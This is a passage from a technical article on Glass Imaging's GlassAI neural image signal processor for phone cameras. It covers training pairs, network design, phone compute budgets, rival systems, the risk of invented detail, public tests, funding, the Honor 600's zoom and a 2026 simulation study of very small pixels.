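A better camera can supply the target pictures for training. *Learned Smartphone ISP on Mobile NPUs with Deep Learning* describes a 2021 competition whose organisers provided pairs of pictures from a Sony phone sensor and a professional 102-megapixel camera, and required the networks to run on real phones. But two cameras side by side have slightly different views, so their pictures never line up perfectly. If an edge is sometimes a pixel too far left and sometimes a pixel too far right, the network learns to blur it.

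Samsung's researchers avoided this by using one phone for both pictures. For *DRIFT*, Majee, Ebenezer and colleagues (2026) put a Galaxy S24 Ultra on a tripod and took 11 ordinary frames of each scene, then 11 more at low gain, usually with longer exposures. They merged the second set into a clean picture to pair with the first set, and collected 1,300 such pairs. A tripod removes the hand shake of ordinary use, so they also recorded 1,200 handheld bursts, extracted the movement between frames and applied it to the tripod pictures. The pairs line up well and contain real sensor noise. However, the clean and noisy pictures were taken through the same lens and have the same blur, so a network can't learn to correct the lens from them.

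Simulation can produce a matched pair of images by degrading a sharp picture with the formula from the first section, RAW = S(h ∗ x) + n, using the measured PSF as h. The two images line up exactly, and any sharp photograph can be used. Luo and colleagues also account for distance by dividing the scene into slices by depth, blurring each slice with the PSF for that depth, adding the slices together and then adding noise.

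Li and colleagues state that Glass Imaging typically obtains its pairs from real cameras through its automated measurements, but they don't explain how. Bishop calls the training self-supervised "in a way" because nobody has to label the pictures. For its June 2026 study of small pixels, the company used simulated cameras, with more than 11,000 simulated pairs for each.

A network trained on simulated pairs also learns the simulation's mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested how much an inaccurate PSF matters. They blurred 500 sharp pictures with their own estimate of a lens's PSF, did the same with estimates from other methods, and trained deblurring networks on the results. The networks trained on the more accurate estimate were better at restoring 100 new pictures blurred with the true PSF. This test was simulated, but the researchers also report visible improvements in real photographs.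 The findings support Glass Imaging's decision to invest so much in its lab.

### Why one network does everything

The computer adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers it learns) as it does in joint design, but the lens stays fixed. Li and colleagues used about 100,000 rounds per camera.

The company's main argument for a single network is that a conventional ISP loses information at each step. Shivansh Rao, one of its machine learning engineers, told PetaPixel that later steps can never recover what earlier ones discard. For example, noise filters are designed to avoid averaging across edges, but a blurred edge is a slope several pixels wide, and a filter with no information about the lens may flatten part of the slope or leave it noisy. If the lens always spreads a sharp edge over four pixels, a network trained on that lens can treat a slope of that width as good evidence of a sharp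 edge.

Conventional demosaicing methods have a similar problem because they assume that the red, green and blue parts of an edge coincide. If the lens shifts red by half a pixel, these methods produce false colours, which the next step may sharpen. Vishal Vinod, another of the company's engineers, makes this point in PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Glass Imaging’s Groundbreaking Photo Enhancing Tech Different*.

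Attar said that lens correction matters most on a sunny day, while indoors it is about as important as noise reduction. At about 0.1 lux, which is nearly dark, noise dominates. Blur one pixel wide is then a minor problem, because a user would be grateful for one good megapixel out of twelve.

### Inside the network

Li and colleagues published an outline of the design in June 2026. The network receives one RAW frame and returns a full-colour picture with the same number of pixels. It also receives a value for each pixel that describes its noise and exposure, which lets it process bright and dark pictures differently. A small first stage makes an initial estimate of the colours, and about six larger blocks follow, each with roughly 128 channels. The network has 45 to 50 convolutional layers and 4.5 million parameters.

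A channel is a version of the picture that brings out one feature, such as vertical edges. A convolutional layer calculates each value in a new channel as a weighted sum of a small neighbourhood in all the old channels, with the same weights everywhere in the picture. Between layers there is usually a non-linear operation, such as replacing negative values with zero, which lets the network sharpen an edge and smooth the plain wall beside it. Without this operation, the layers would amount to one fixed filter, which would amplify noise as ordinary deconvolution does.

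The six blocks are residual blocks, which add a correction to their input:

output = input + F(input)

A block that has nothing to improve can leave the picture almost unchanged by making F close to zero, which makes deep networks much easier to train. Each block also has a gate that adjusts how strongly fine detail passes through. On the phone, the blocks collapse into plain convolutions. Engineers can do this because two convolutions running side by side are equivalent to one:

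(k₁ ∗ x) + (k₂ ∗ x) = (k₁ + k₂) ∗ x

The phone can therefore run a simpler network than the one the company trained and still get the same result.

Each output pixel depends on an area of the RAW frame about 150 to 200 pixels wide, called the receptive field. The field must be wider than the PSF, because light from one point in the scene lands on every pixel the PSF covers, and a smaller field would miss some of it. It should be much wider, because those pixels also contain light from neighbouring points, and separating that light requires pixels even farther away.

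A one-dimensional example shows how far this goes. Suppose a lens puts two thirds of each point's light on the correct pixel and one third on the next pixel to the right:

recorded(i) = ⅔ × true(i) + ⅓ × true(i − 1)

Solving this for the true value gives

true(i) = 1.5 × recorded(i) − 0.75 × recorded(i − 1) + 0.375 × recorded(i − 2) − …

The blur is only two pixels wide, but the exact correction uses every pixel to the left, with weights that halve at each step and take seven steps to fall to about 0.01. A real PSF on a sensor with tiny pixels is much wider. Even without aberration, the diffraction spot on the Honor telephoto from the first section covers about six pixels. The Hex Bayer pattern also repeats only every eight pixels, so a small receptive field would contain few samples of each colour.

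A convolutional network applies the same weights across the whole picture, but a real lens blurs the corners differently from the centre. Attar said in 2023 that GlassAI could correct aberrations anywhere on the sensor. The inputs that Li and colleagues list for their published design don't include a pixel's position, so their network would have to infer the right correction from how the blur looks locally. The commercial version may well receive the position as an additional input.

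### Running it on a phone

Aggarwal's slides divide the work on the phone into three stages. Software first aligns the RAW frames of the burst. The network then merges and restores them. Finally, software combines different exposures to cover a wide range of brightness and applies tone mapping.

Aligning the frames first makes sense for this kind of network. Majee and colleagues found that a transformer, a network in which every part of the picture can influence every other part, corrected large shifts between frames much better than their convolutional network. But they rejected transformers as "prohibitively slow" on a phone.

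Tone mapping comes last mainly for commercial reasons. The network normally produces a linear picture, in which pixel values are still proportional to the amount of light, and phone makers add their own look. Attar said that if ten manufacturers bought the same colour processing, their phones would all produce the same colours. Glass Imaging can supply tone mapping too if a customer wants it.

The network needs about 0.9 trillion multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition) per megapixel. It would need 4.5 trillion if it used all 4.5 million parameters at every pixel, so most of the layers probably work on a coarser grid, with one position for every four or five pixels. That would also help explain the large receptive field, because each step on a coarse grid covers more of the picture.

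At 0.9 trillion multiply-adds per megapixel, a 12.5-megapixel photo takes about 11 trillion. Phones run networks like this on a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip designed for such arithmetic. Chip makers rate NPUs in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) and usually count a multiply-add as two operations, so an NPU rated at 100 TOPS can do at most 50 trillion multiply-adds per second.

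Jon Peddie Research expected 100 TOPS from Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, which appeared in phones in late 2025. Counterpoint Research gives the same figure for MediaTek's Dimensity 9500. Apple's equivalent has stayed at about 35 TOPS since 2023, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), which warns that manufacturers measure these figures under different conditions. At those peak rates, the published network would take the following times:

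| Task | Multiply-adds | Time at 100 TOPS | Time at 35 TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5-megapixel photo from one frame | 11 trillion | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| 12.5-megapixel photo from a burst | 14 trillion | 0.3 s | 0.8 s |
| 200-megapixel photo from one frame | 180 trillion | 3.6 s | 10 s |
| One second of 4K video at 30 frames | 224 trillion | 4.5 s | 13 s |

The burst version takes 1.1 trillion multiply-adds per megapixel of output, so merging ten frames adds little computation. Zooming to 4x by cropping takes the same amount of computation as the ordinary photo, because the crop from a 200-megapixel sensor has 12.5 megapixels.

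Real phones are slower than the table suggests, because few networks use an NPU's full capacity. Much of the time goes into moving data. Even on a grid with a quarter as many positions as the picture has pixels, 128 channels of a 12.5-megapixel picture amount to 400 million numbers per layer, so a phone is likely to process the picture in tiles. Near the border of a tile, the network needs pixels from the neighbouring tiles. A network with a receptive field of 200 pixels has to process an area 712 pixels wide to get exact results for a tile 512 pixels wide, which nearly doubles the work. Bishop told CXOTalk that the processing takes less than a second. Even with these slowdowns, the arithmetic makes that plausible for a picture of about 12 megapixels on a fast chip.

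Video is much harder to process. A 4K frame has about 8.3 megapixels, so 30 frames per second require about 224 trillion multiply-adds every second. This is nearly 450 TOPS, about four and a half times the peak of a 100-TOPS chip. Yet in January 2026 Glass Imaging announced real-time 4K RAW video at 30 frames per second on the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 (*GlassAI Enables Real-Time RAW Video Processing on Snapdragon® 8 Elite*, 2026).

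The announcement fits the arithmetic if the video network is much smaller than the published one. At 100 TOPS, it could use at most 0.2 trillion multiply-adds per megapixel, which is less than a quarter of the published figure. At half that rate, it could use only about a ninth. The company's engineers did say they had tailored the models to Qualcomm's NPU. But a smaller network will generally restore less detail, so the picture quality in the June 2026 study doesn't show how good the video will be.

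Faster chips will narrow the gap. Qualcomm launched two successors with a new NPU on 22 September 2026 (Killian, 2026, *Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 Hits 5GHz With Neural Fusion Gaming*). Running the full photo network on 4K video would still take several times the 2025 chips' rated speed, and a phone would have to sustain that without overheating or draining its battery.

### Earlier and rival networks

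Other researchers had developed most of the ideas behind GlassAI. Li and colleagues mention FlexISP, a 2014 method that treated the steps of an ISP as one mathematical problem, and a 2016 network that did demosaicing and noise reduction together and clearly outperformed separate steps. DeepISP in 2019 and PyNET in 2020 each replaced the whole chain from RAW data to finished picture with one learned model. These networks generally aimed for good-looking pictures and did not correct a particular lens. Others corrected particular lenses, in one case as early as 2011 with measured PSFs, but usually as a separate step.

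Work on bursts developed in parallel. Google's 2019 handheld super-resolution method, which Super Res Zoom uses, merges frames with hand-designed formulas. Later systems learned from examples how to align and merge frames. Two of them, Burstormer (2023) and BurstM (2024), need far more computation than GlassAI. Li and colleagues put Burstormer at 15.5 trillion multiply-adds per megapixel and BurstM at 47 trillion. Most of BurstM's computation comes from working on a grid four times finer in each direction, and without that the figure would be about 2.9 trillion. Burstormer would need almost four seconds to process a 12.5-megapixel photo on a 100-TOPS chip running at full speed. It also relies on an operation that Snapdragon NPUs do not support directly, as Majee and colleagues found, so a real phone might take even longer.

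Glass Imaging's main contribution was to combine ideas from published research. Its network corrects the blur, noise and colour pattern of one camera module together and is small enough for a phone. The automated lab makes it practical to repeat the process for many cameras. This is a significant engineering achievement, but competitors can use the same research.

Samsung's DRIFT is the closest published rival. Its first network takes 11 frames, reduces noise, demosaics and, if required, increases resolution. It processes a 12-megapixel burst in 3.2 seconds on the NPU of a Snapdragon 8 Elite, the chip before the one in Glass Imaging's video demonstration. A second network, trained to imitate a slower conventional program, does the tone mapping in another half second. Engineers can adjust its contrast and brightness without retraining it, so they keep some of the control they would lose with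 a single network. If a manufacturer using GlassAI finds skin too smooth, it may have no single setting to change, although it can still adjust tone and colour afterwards.

The startup Visionary.ai has a product even closer to GlassAI. It runs an ISP entirely on an NPU and trains a network for each sensor, which takes hours, according to PetaPixel's *A Look at the ‘World’s First’ Full AI-Based Image Signal Processor* (2026). Conventional software still controls exposure and white balance. The company expects the most visible gains in low light, where noise is the main problem. Noise and colour pattern depend on the sensor, but blur depends mostly on the lens, so training for the sensor alone would miss much of what Glass Imaging sets out to correct. DeepISP and PyNET had replaced the full chain years before this “world's first” product, at least in research.

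### Recovered and invented detail

GlassAI's critics and its founders agree that the RAW data doesn't completely determine the picture. If d is a pattern of stripes too fine for the lens to transmit, then h ∗ d is zero, and the scenes x and x + d produce exactly the same RAW data. No program can distinguish them from that data alone, so Luo and colleagues describe prior assumptions as crucial for reversing blur.

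Bayes' rule describes how the data and the assumptions combine:

probability of a scene, given the RAW data ∝ probability of the RAW data, given the scene × probability of the scene

The first factor on the right comes from the physics of the camera. The second is the prior, which the network learns from its training pictures. The first factor outweighs the prior when the signal is strong, but the result depends mostly on the prior when the signal is weak.

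For example, a small letter on a distant sign could be an e or a c. After blurring, the crossbar of an e would darken one pixel by 2 percent, and the typical noise is also 2 percent. Suppose that nine out of ten such letters in the training pictures were e's, and the rest were c's. The sign actually has a c, and the pixel happens to have exactly the brightness a c would produce without noise. If the noise is bell-shaped, that reading is exp(2² ÷ (2 × 2²)), or about 1.65, times as likely from a c as from an e. But e's were nine times as common in training, so e remains the better guess by about 5.5 to 1, even though it is wrong.

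If the phone averages 16 frames, the noise falls to 0.5 percent, and a c is exp(2² ÷ (2 × 0.5²)), or nearly 3,000, times as likely to produce the same reading. With the prior included, the odds now favor a c by about 330 to 1. Averaging a burst therefore reduces the influence of the prior as well as the grain in the picture.

What the network draws when it is uncertain depends on the penalty used in training. If the penalty is the squared error, the best output is the average of all the possible scenes, weighted by their probabilities. In the single-frame example, that is a crossbar at about 85 percent of full strength. If e's and c's had been equally common in the training pictures, it would be a faint smudge at 38 percent. Penalising the absolute error instead gives sharper pictures, because the best output is then the middle value of the possibilities, which in the example is a full crossbar.

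Adversarial training strengthens this tendency. A second network learns to distinguish restored pictures from clean ones, and the first learns to produce pictures that the second classifies as clean. A smudge looks unrealistic, so the training favors drawing a definite letter even if the evidence for it is poor.

Glass Imaging replies that it trains its network, GlassAI, to restore only what the sensor can support. Rao told PetaPixel that it recovers "genuine detail the optics actually captured". Vinod contrasted GlassAI with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, which can fill in missing texture and turn unreadable text into meaningless shapes resembling letters. Li and colleagues report that a single frame taken in dim light comes out smoother and less detailed, which they attribute to training the network to avoid hallucination.

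The reply is believable where the training pictures disagree, because a squared-error penalty would produce smoothing there. It is less convincing where they mostly agree, as they might for letters, bricks or eyelashes. In those cases the average of the pictures is a definite shape, which the network can draw clearly even from weak evidence. Li and colleagues say only that they used standard training objectives, which could include ones that reward a realistic appearance.

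The network's small size somewhat limits how much detail it can invent. With 4.5 million parameters, it can store far less about the world than a large image generator. Its receptive field is about 200 pixels wide, little more than 1 percent of the width of a 200-megapixel picture, so it can't use the rest of a large face when it reconstructs an eye. But the subjects people zoom in on, such as a distant face or a whole word, can easily fit inside that field.

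Attar calls the distinction "totally a gray area". He told CXOTalk that every colour camera guesses missing values during demosaicing. He would call replacing a 100-by-100-pixel area with a made-up flower generative, but not correcting a few pixels here and there. Showing distant text photographed with an iPhone, he estimated that Apple's processing had invented shapes 4 to 10 pixels across, while GlassAI's guesses covered only one or two pixels. The company chose that example, but conventional processing does also invent detail.

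But an error's size is not a reliable measure of its importance. One or two wrong pixels don't matter in a tree, but they can turn a c into an e or a 3 into an 8. In the same interview, the host complained that a towel in a heavily zoomed GlassAI picture looked plasticky. Bishop replied that the camera had captured no texture there and that the network had corrected only the edges. In that case, at least, the network left the surface smooth instead of making up a weave.

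Comparing a picture with the real object can settle such questions. Attar suggested photographing a business card on a wall and then walking up to it. Automatic quality scores are less reliable, even when they compare a picture with the correct one. Majee and colleagues tried a popular training objective that rewards similarity as measured by another neural network. It produced a faint grid across the picture, yet this version matched or beat their final one on all four of the standard scores they used for noise reduction. They then showed 60 pairs of crops to eleven image-quality experts, who preferred the version without the grid in 63 percent of their answers and the one with it in 28 percent. Some commented that the grid could pass for real detail in busy areas.

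## Public tests, funding and the first phone, 2023 to spring 2026

Outsiders had few chances to compare a GlassAI picture with the real scene. Glass Imaging arranged most public comparisons itself. The main exceptions were a laboratory test and a photography magazine's visit, both in 2024.

### From iPhone pictures to live video

Glass Imaging published its first comparison in November 2023, using the 5x telephoto camera of an iPhone 15 Pro Max. That camera has an F/2.8 lens with a 120 mm equivalent focal length (the same view as a 120 mm lens on a full-frame camera). The company set Apple's finished pictures beside its own versions of the same shots. Both came from the same lens and sensor, so the differences were due to software. But Glass Imaging chose the scenes, did the processing and judged the results. It was free to publish only the scenes that suited its network, while Apple's software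 has to work on everything its customers photograph.

Its versions were also more colourful. Attar told PetaPixel that tiny pixels produce a lot of coloured speckle, and that phones remove it so aggressively that fine detail loses its colour. For example, a thin red thread on grey cloth turns greyish when the software averages its colour with its surroundings. GlassAI analyses a larger area to work out which pixels belong to the thread. This explanation is plausible, but a viewer can't tell from two pictures how red the thread really was.

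The company then sent its software to DXOMARK, a French firm that tests and ranks phone cameras. DXOMARK ran it on a Motorola Edge 40 Pro. The phone's telephoto score rose by 50 points, which put it among the top 15 phones in the firm's database and ahead of the iPhone 15 Pro Max, according to PetaPixel's *Google Ventures Backs Company Making Smartphones as Good as ‘Real’ Cameras* (2024). The article calls this almost a doubling, so the original score must have been a little over 50.

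DXOMARK's measurements are the best evidence for GlassAI from these years because they came from an outside laboratory. For a normal zoom test, DXOMARK takes more than 400 pictures of charts and real scenes, in light from 20 to 1,000 lux. Its chief executive, Frédéric Guichard, confirmed that GlassAI had significantly improved telephoto quality and reduced noise on this phone.

The phone was easy to improve, though. DXOMARK had found the unmodified version's pictures "pretty much unusable" at 100 mm and beyond, and DXOMARK's *Motorola Edge 40 Pro* lists limited long-range zoom among the phone's drawbacks. The hardware was better than those results suggest. The telephoto camera has an F/1.6 lens and 1.22 µm pixels, so the diffraction spot is about 2.1 µm across in green light, less than two pixels. Diffraction therefore destroyed little of the detail these pixels could register. Most of the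 loss must have come from aberration, noise and Motorola's processing, all of which GlassAI can do something about. Cameras with much smaller pixels are harder to improve.

The Motorola may have gained its lead over the iPhone between 50 and 120 mm, where the iPhone has to crop images from its wide-angle main camera. DXOMARK's telephoto score includes that range, as it covers roughly 40 to 300 mm. At 120 mm, the Motorola can hardly have recorded more detail than the iPhone. Its telephoto lens has an equivalent focal length of only 50 mm, so it has to crop its 12 megapixels to about 2, while the iPhone still has all 12. A full DXOMARK report on the modified phone would settle the matter, but none appears to have been published.

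DXOMARK's *Smartphone camera image quality test protocol* says the aim is a score "matching real users' preferences", which is different from measuring accuracy. Testers compare pictures with reference scenes and deduct points for artefacts, so they would probably notice crudely invented details. But a neatly drawn wrong letter on a distant sign might not lower a phone's score.

PetaPixel wanted to see a picture that the company had not prepared, and visited its headquarters in 2024. Staff flew a DJI drone outside the building, took a photograph and processed the RAW file with GlassAI. PetaPixel's *Glass Imaging Raises $20 Million Funding Round to Expand AI Imaging Tech* (2025) identifies the drone as a Mini 4. The journalist compared the result with the drone's ordinary picture at full size and judged by eye that the wrinkles on people's faces and the bumps on the roof were real. The journalist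 had just seen the roof in person, so was in a good position to judge. But this was only one photograph, the company had picked the place and the camera, and it must have trained a network for the drone beforehand.

In October 2024 GlassAI ran live on stage at the Snapdragon Summit, the chip maker Qualcomm's event in Hawaii. PetaPixel's *Glass Imaging’s Incredible AI Tech Transforms Smartphone Image Quality* describes a contest between an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Qualcomm reference device, a phone built to show manufacturers what Qualcomm's chips can do. The two phones had different lenses, sensors and software, so nobody could tell how much GlassAI had contributed. The demonstration did show that a phone could capture a burst and process it on the spot. Qualcomm also had a commercial reason to host it, because a neural network for cameras that needs a fast NPU helps sell expensive chips.

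Some specialists remained doubtful. In a comment on Image Sensors World's *Glass Imaging raises $20mn* (2025), one reader wrote that real products were hard to imagine until the company solved power consumption and delay. Another replied by pointing to the Hawaii demonstration, which was a good answer to the concern about delay but not the one about power.

The company returned to the summit in 2025 with live video, and on 26 January 2026 it announced that the video software was ready for phones. The announcement's main clip compares a 2x lens with ordinary processing, a 2x lens with GlassAI, and a 3x lens for reference. According to Glass Imaging, the 2x lens with GlassAI recovers more detail than the 3x lens. If the sensors are alike, the 3x lens spreads a subject over 2.25 times as many pixels, so this would be a considerable achievement. However, the announcement gives no specifications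 for either camera, and a manufacturer that can afford a 3x lens could use GlassAI with it too. The company also promised that the software would not cause "excessive battery drain", but it did not say how much power the software uses or how long a phone can record before overheating.

### Investors and the licensing business

Glass Imaging earns money by licensing its software to manufacturers. In 2023, Attar described the product as a software library that a phone maker builds into its camera system. For each camera on a phone, the company trains separate networks for bright light, low light and zoom, so a phone with four cameras would need twelve networks. Optics and Photonics News lists the corresponding products as Neural ISP, Neural Night and Neural Zoom. Attar also considered a public iPhone app, but it was not a priority.

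The software appeals to manufacturers because it improves the camera without a new part. It takes up no space in the phone, and a licence may well be cheaper than a telephoto module. One weakness of Glass Imaging's business is that there are few large phone makers, and most have their own imaging teams, which have to agree to let a supplier's network replace much of their work. Attar expected GlassAI to be in some phones in 2024, but it did not reach one until 2026.

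LDV Capital led Glass Imaging's first seed round in 2021, with GroundUP Ventures also investing, according to Verdict. StartupIntros, a database of startup funding, lists that round as $2.2 million, announced in March 2022. In February 2024 the company announced an "extended seed" round of $9.3 million, led by GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company. Future Ventures, Abstract Ventures and LDV Capital also invested. In May 2025 the software investor Insight Partners led a $20 million round that valued the company at about $100 million. GV, Future Ventures and Abstract Ventures took part, and Praveen Akkiraju of Insight joined the board.

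The three rounds add up to $31.5 million. Some reports round this up to $32 million, while Constantin gives about $30 million. The lower figure may be rounded, or Constantin may have counted the first $2.2 million as part of the extended seed round, which would make the total $29.3 million.

### The Honor 600 and its zoom

The Honor 600, made by the Chinese company Honor, is the first phone on sale known to use GlassAI. Customers in the United Arab Emirates could order it in April 2026, and British sales began on 7 May at £549.99, according to TechRadar's *‘An impressive phone that punches above its price’*. The phone runs on Qualcomm's mid-range Snapdragon 7 Gen 4 chip. Glass Imaging had demonstrated GlassAI on Qualcomm's top chips, so the neural network in the Honor 600 is probably smaller or slower than the one in the demonstrations.

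The Honor 600 has no telephoto camera. It zooms by cropping to the middle of the sensor in its main camera, which has 200 megapixels and an F/1.9 lens. This table shows how that affects a 12.5-megapixel picture, assuming the phone bins pixels in groups of 16 at 1x and groups of 4 at 2x. The last column gives the contrast that a flawless lens would leave, in green light, in the finest stripes that pixels of that size can register.

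| Zoom | Sensor pixels used | Effective pixel pitch | Light per effective pixel | Contrast in finest stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 200 million | 2.24 µm | 1 | 71% |
| 2x | 50 million | 1.12 µm | 1/4 | 43% |
| 4x | 12.5 million | 0.56 µm | 1/16 | 2% |
| 10x | 2 million | 0.56 µm | 1/16 | 2% |
| 30x | 0.22 million | 0.56 µm | 1/16 | 2% |

At 1x the camera has plenty of light and contrast, and a conventional ISP can do a decent job. Shot noise relative to the signal doubles at 2x and quadruples at 4x. The 4x picture still has one sensor pixel for every pixel in the file, which is presumably why the phone's marketing calls this zoom "lossless". *AI without the hype* (Bagchi, 2026), a paid article, repeats the term. The term is accurate for the number of pixels but not for the detail, because even a perfect lens would leave hardly any contrast in the finest stripes.

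GlassAI is used when the phone zooms, because zooming, Rao told PetaPixel, effectively means shooting with the tiny native pixels of a Hex Bayer sensor. How much it can improve the picture depends on how fine the detail is. In a 4x picture, stripes that repeat every four pixels keep about 43 percent of their contrast behind a perfect lens, so the software only needs to multiply it by 2.3. Stripes that repeat every two pixels keep 2 percent, and restoring them would multiply the noise by about 50. Aberration lowers both percentages. GlassAI can therefore make a 4x picture look much crisper, but most of the real improvement will be in moderately fine detail.

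Beyond 4x zoom, the phone uses fewer sensor pixels than the saved photo contains, and at 30x it enlarges an area of about 544 by 408 pixels. Merging a burst of frames reduces noise but can add almost no finer detail, because an F/1.9 lens transmits nothing finer than about 960 cycles per millimetre and the pixels already register up to 890. Any further detail has to come from what a neural network has learned from other pictures.

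Independent reviewers found a similar pattern. TechRadar's reviewer photographed a waterside building in Bath at several settings and was impressed by how the balcony railings and stonework came out, particularly at 4x. At 8x to 12x, the phone's "AI superzoom" straightened wobbly lines and improved blurry textures, but the results looked much less clean than optical zoom. The reviewer also found some distant scenes washed out on overcast days. This more likely comes from tone mapping than from GlassAI, which normally leaves that step to the manufacturer.

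Expert Reviews' reviewer was more critical, calling the zoom "fairly rudimentary", finding little use for it much past 10x, and describing pictures near 30x as smudgy and pixellated. By then Honor had cut the price to £399, but the Nothing Phone (4a) Pro had a real telephoto camera for £379. tbreak's *Honor 600 Review* calls the Nothing Phone 4a's camera system more versatile because of its 3.5x periscope lens, and Yanko Design's *HONOR 600 Review* lists the lack of a telephoto camera among the Honor's faults.

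None of this isolates GlassAI's contribution, because Honor has a lot of its own imaging software. Honor advertises an AI image engine that enhances telephoto shots. Gadget Pilipinas reports that the more expensive Honor 600 Pro, which also has a 200-megapixel main camera, uses a technique Honor calls "E2E AI Remosaic". Remosaicing converts a coarse colour pattern such as Hex Bayer into the ordinary Bayer pattern, so that a conventional ISP can process it. Glass Imaging's network is supposed to make that step unnecessary, at least in its video version. Honor therefore seems to have two ways of handling the same full-resolution data, and neither company has publicly explained when the phone uses each.

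The crisp 4x pictures are what GlassAI ought to produce. Honor's own software is perhaps the likelier source of the straightened lines at 12x, which sound more like the work of a program that redraws what it recognises. However, Glass Imaging's staff say GlassAI works across the zoom range. Almost everything published about GlassAI's role in the phone comes from them. In the article, Bagchi praises Honor's AI at length but never mentions Glass Imaging.

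A better test would be to photograph the same scene with the Honor 600 and the previous year's Honor 400. According to Expert Reviews, the two phones have the same cameras, and the Honor 400 came out before any phone is known to have used GlassAI, so the photographs would show fairly directly what the new software had changed. Expert Reviews didn't publish such a pair, but its reviewer described the cameras as "stagnant" and reported no leap in zoom quality. That is a mildly bad sign for GlassAI, though the remark was mainly about hardware.

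The Honor 600 Pro, at £899.99, has a periscope telephoto camera with 3.5x optical zoom, so Honor also did not treat software as a full substitute for a lens.

### "10x" and "DSLR quality"

In its May 2025 funding announcement, Glass Imaging claimed that GlassAI boosts camera performance "10x". It didn't say which quantity grows tenfold, and the figure is best read as advertising. Sharpness in ordinary pictures can't improve that much. At 1x, a perfect lens on the Honor 600 would already preserve 71 percent of the contrast in the finest stripes, so software could raise it by a factor of 1.4 at most before exaggerating it. A tenfold gain is possible for faint detail that the lens has weakened to a tenth of its contrast. A tenfold reduction in noise is also possible in a smooth area such as a clear sky, by averaging 100 pixels, but ordinary noise filters can do that too. The closest thing to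 an independent figure is DXOMARK's, which was a little under twofold for the telephoto score of one weak phone.

The company's stated goal of "DSLR quality" from smartphones is easier to test, because the size of the lens opening limits how much light a camera can gather. Amateur Photographer gives the main camera of the 600 Pro an equivalent focal length of 24 mm. If the Honor 600 has the same equivalent focal length, its real focal length is about 6.3 mm and its lens opening is about 3.3 mm wide. A full-frame camera with a modest F/4 zoom lens set to 24 mm has a 6 mm opening, which gathers about three times as much light. The phone can make up for that by merging three or four frames if nothing moves. At 1x, then, a phone with good software can plausibly match a large camera with an ordinary lens, especially when people view the pictures on a small screen.

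Honor uses GlassAI for zoom, where a full-frame camera has a large advantage over the phone. At 96 mm, the equivalent of 4x, the F/4 lens has an opening 24 mm wide and gathers about 50 times as much light from the same subject as the phone does. At that setting, a 24-megapixel full-frame camera can record about 3,000 pairs of dark and light stripes across the picture, and a perfect lens would preserve more than three quarters of their contrast. The phone's lens resolves at most about 2,200 pairs, with almost no contrast.

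## The June 2026 study of very small pixels

At 4x zoom, the Honor 600 already uses single pixels of 0.56 µm. In June 2026, Li and colleagues at Glass Imaging published a study of even smaller pixels. Pixels below 0.5 µm need wider lenses, which bring more aberration. Li and colleagues concluded that these pixels still add detail if a neural ISP corrects the aberration.

### The "telephoto physics wall"

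The pixels in phone telephoto cameras have halved in width since 2016, from 1.0 µm in the iPhone 7 Plus to 0.5 µm in the Oppo Find X9 Pro. Those in Samsung's 200-megapixel sensors shrank from 0.64 to 0.50 µm, according to TechInsights' *Comparing the Latest 200 MP Image Sensor Technology*. A 0.5 µm pixel still counted as leading in June 2026, when Samsung's Chinese competitor SmartSens reached that size (TechInsights' *SmartSens Brings 0.5µm 200MP Smartphone Image Sensor to Market, Challenging Samsung* (2026)).

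Li and colleagues use the phrase "telephoto physics wall" for the point where sensors outpace lenses and conventional ISPs. Extra pixels then mostly record blur, caused by diffraction if the lens aperture is narrow and by aberration if it is wide.

The researchers say that designers typically lower the F-number in proportion to the pixel pitch, and they built their experiment around this rule. Their list of twelve phones supports it only loosely. F-number divided by pitch was 2.8 for the iPhone 7 Plus and 2.0 for the iPhone 11 Pro, but 4.4 for the Galaxy S20 Ultra and 4.6 for the Honor Magic8 Pro. The ratio rose sharply around 2020 and has stayed roughly level since.

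### Five simulated cameras

The study simulates one telephoto module with five pixel pitches between 0.75 and 0.35 µm. The F-number falls along with the pitch, from 3.55 to 1.66, so that F-number divided by pitch stays at about 4.7. This holds two things constant:

diffraction spot in pixels = 2.44 × wavelength × F-number ÷ pitch

light per pixel ∝ (pitch ÷ F-number)²

The width of the diffraction spot in pixels and the number of photons each pixel collects both depend only on the ratio of F-number to pixel pitch. In green light the spot is about 6.4 pixels wide in all five cameras. A 0.35 µm pixel has 22 percent of the area of a 0.75 µm pixel, but the F/1.66 lens puts 4.6 times as much light on each square millimetre, so the two pixels collect the same number of photons and have the same shot noise. The remaining differences between the cameras are aberration and how densely the pixels sample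 the scene.

However, keeping conditions the same for each pixel changes them for the picture as a whole. The sensor stays the same size, so the camera with the smallest pixels has 4.6 times as many of them and collects 4.6 times as much light in total. Its lens can also transmit stripes about twice as fine. The study compares a slow lens and large pixels with a fast lens and small pixels, so some of the improvement must come from the lens.

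To simulate the blur, the researchers described the light wave leaving the lens with Zernike polynomials, a standard set of shapes that can be combined to describe any distortion. Manufacturers keep their lens designs secret, so the researchers fitted the polynomials to measurements of real phone cameras and then tuned them by hand. All five cameras share the same wave, cut off at the edge of the aperture, so the wider apertures include more of its most distorted part. The program calculated the PSF from 51 wavelengths. It also modelled the tiny lenses on the sensor, each of which covers a 2-by-2 block of pixels and blurs the four slightly differently.

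The program then applied a Hex Bayer pattern and random noise. For bright light, the signal-to-noise ratio was 35 decibels, meaning the signal was 56 times as strong as the noise. For each camera, the team trained a separate copy of the GlassAI network on more than 11,000 simulated pairs and tested it on 159 new images.

For comparison, the same RAW images went through a simple conventional ISP. It demosaiced them by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each missing colour with a distance-weighted average of the nearest pixels that recorded it. It reduced noise with a bilateral filter and applied light unsharp masking after the usual colour and tone steps.

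### What happened as the pixels shrank

The researchers measured MTF50 by running simulated stripe patterns through the whole process. They also compared photographs with the correct pictures using LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a score that uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look, where zero means no difference. The diffraction limits in this table come from the formula in the first section, applied to green light, and not from the paper.

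| Pixel pitch | F-number | Conventional MTF50, horizontal / vertical | Neural MTF50, horizontal / vertical | Diffraction limit | LPIPS, conventional / neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 µm | 3.55 | 163 / 159 | 482 / 477 | 512 | 0.356 / 0.244 |
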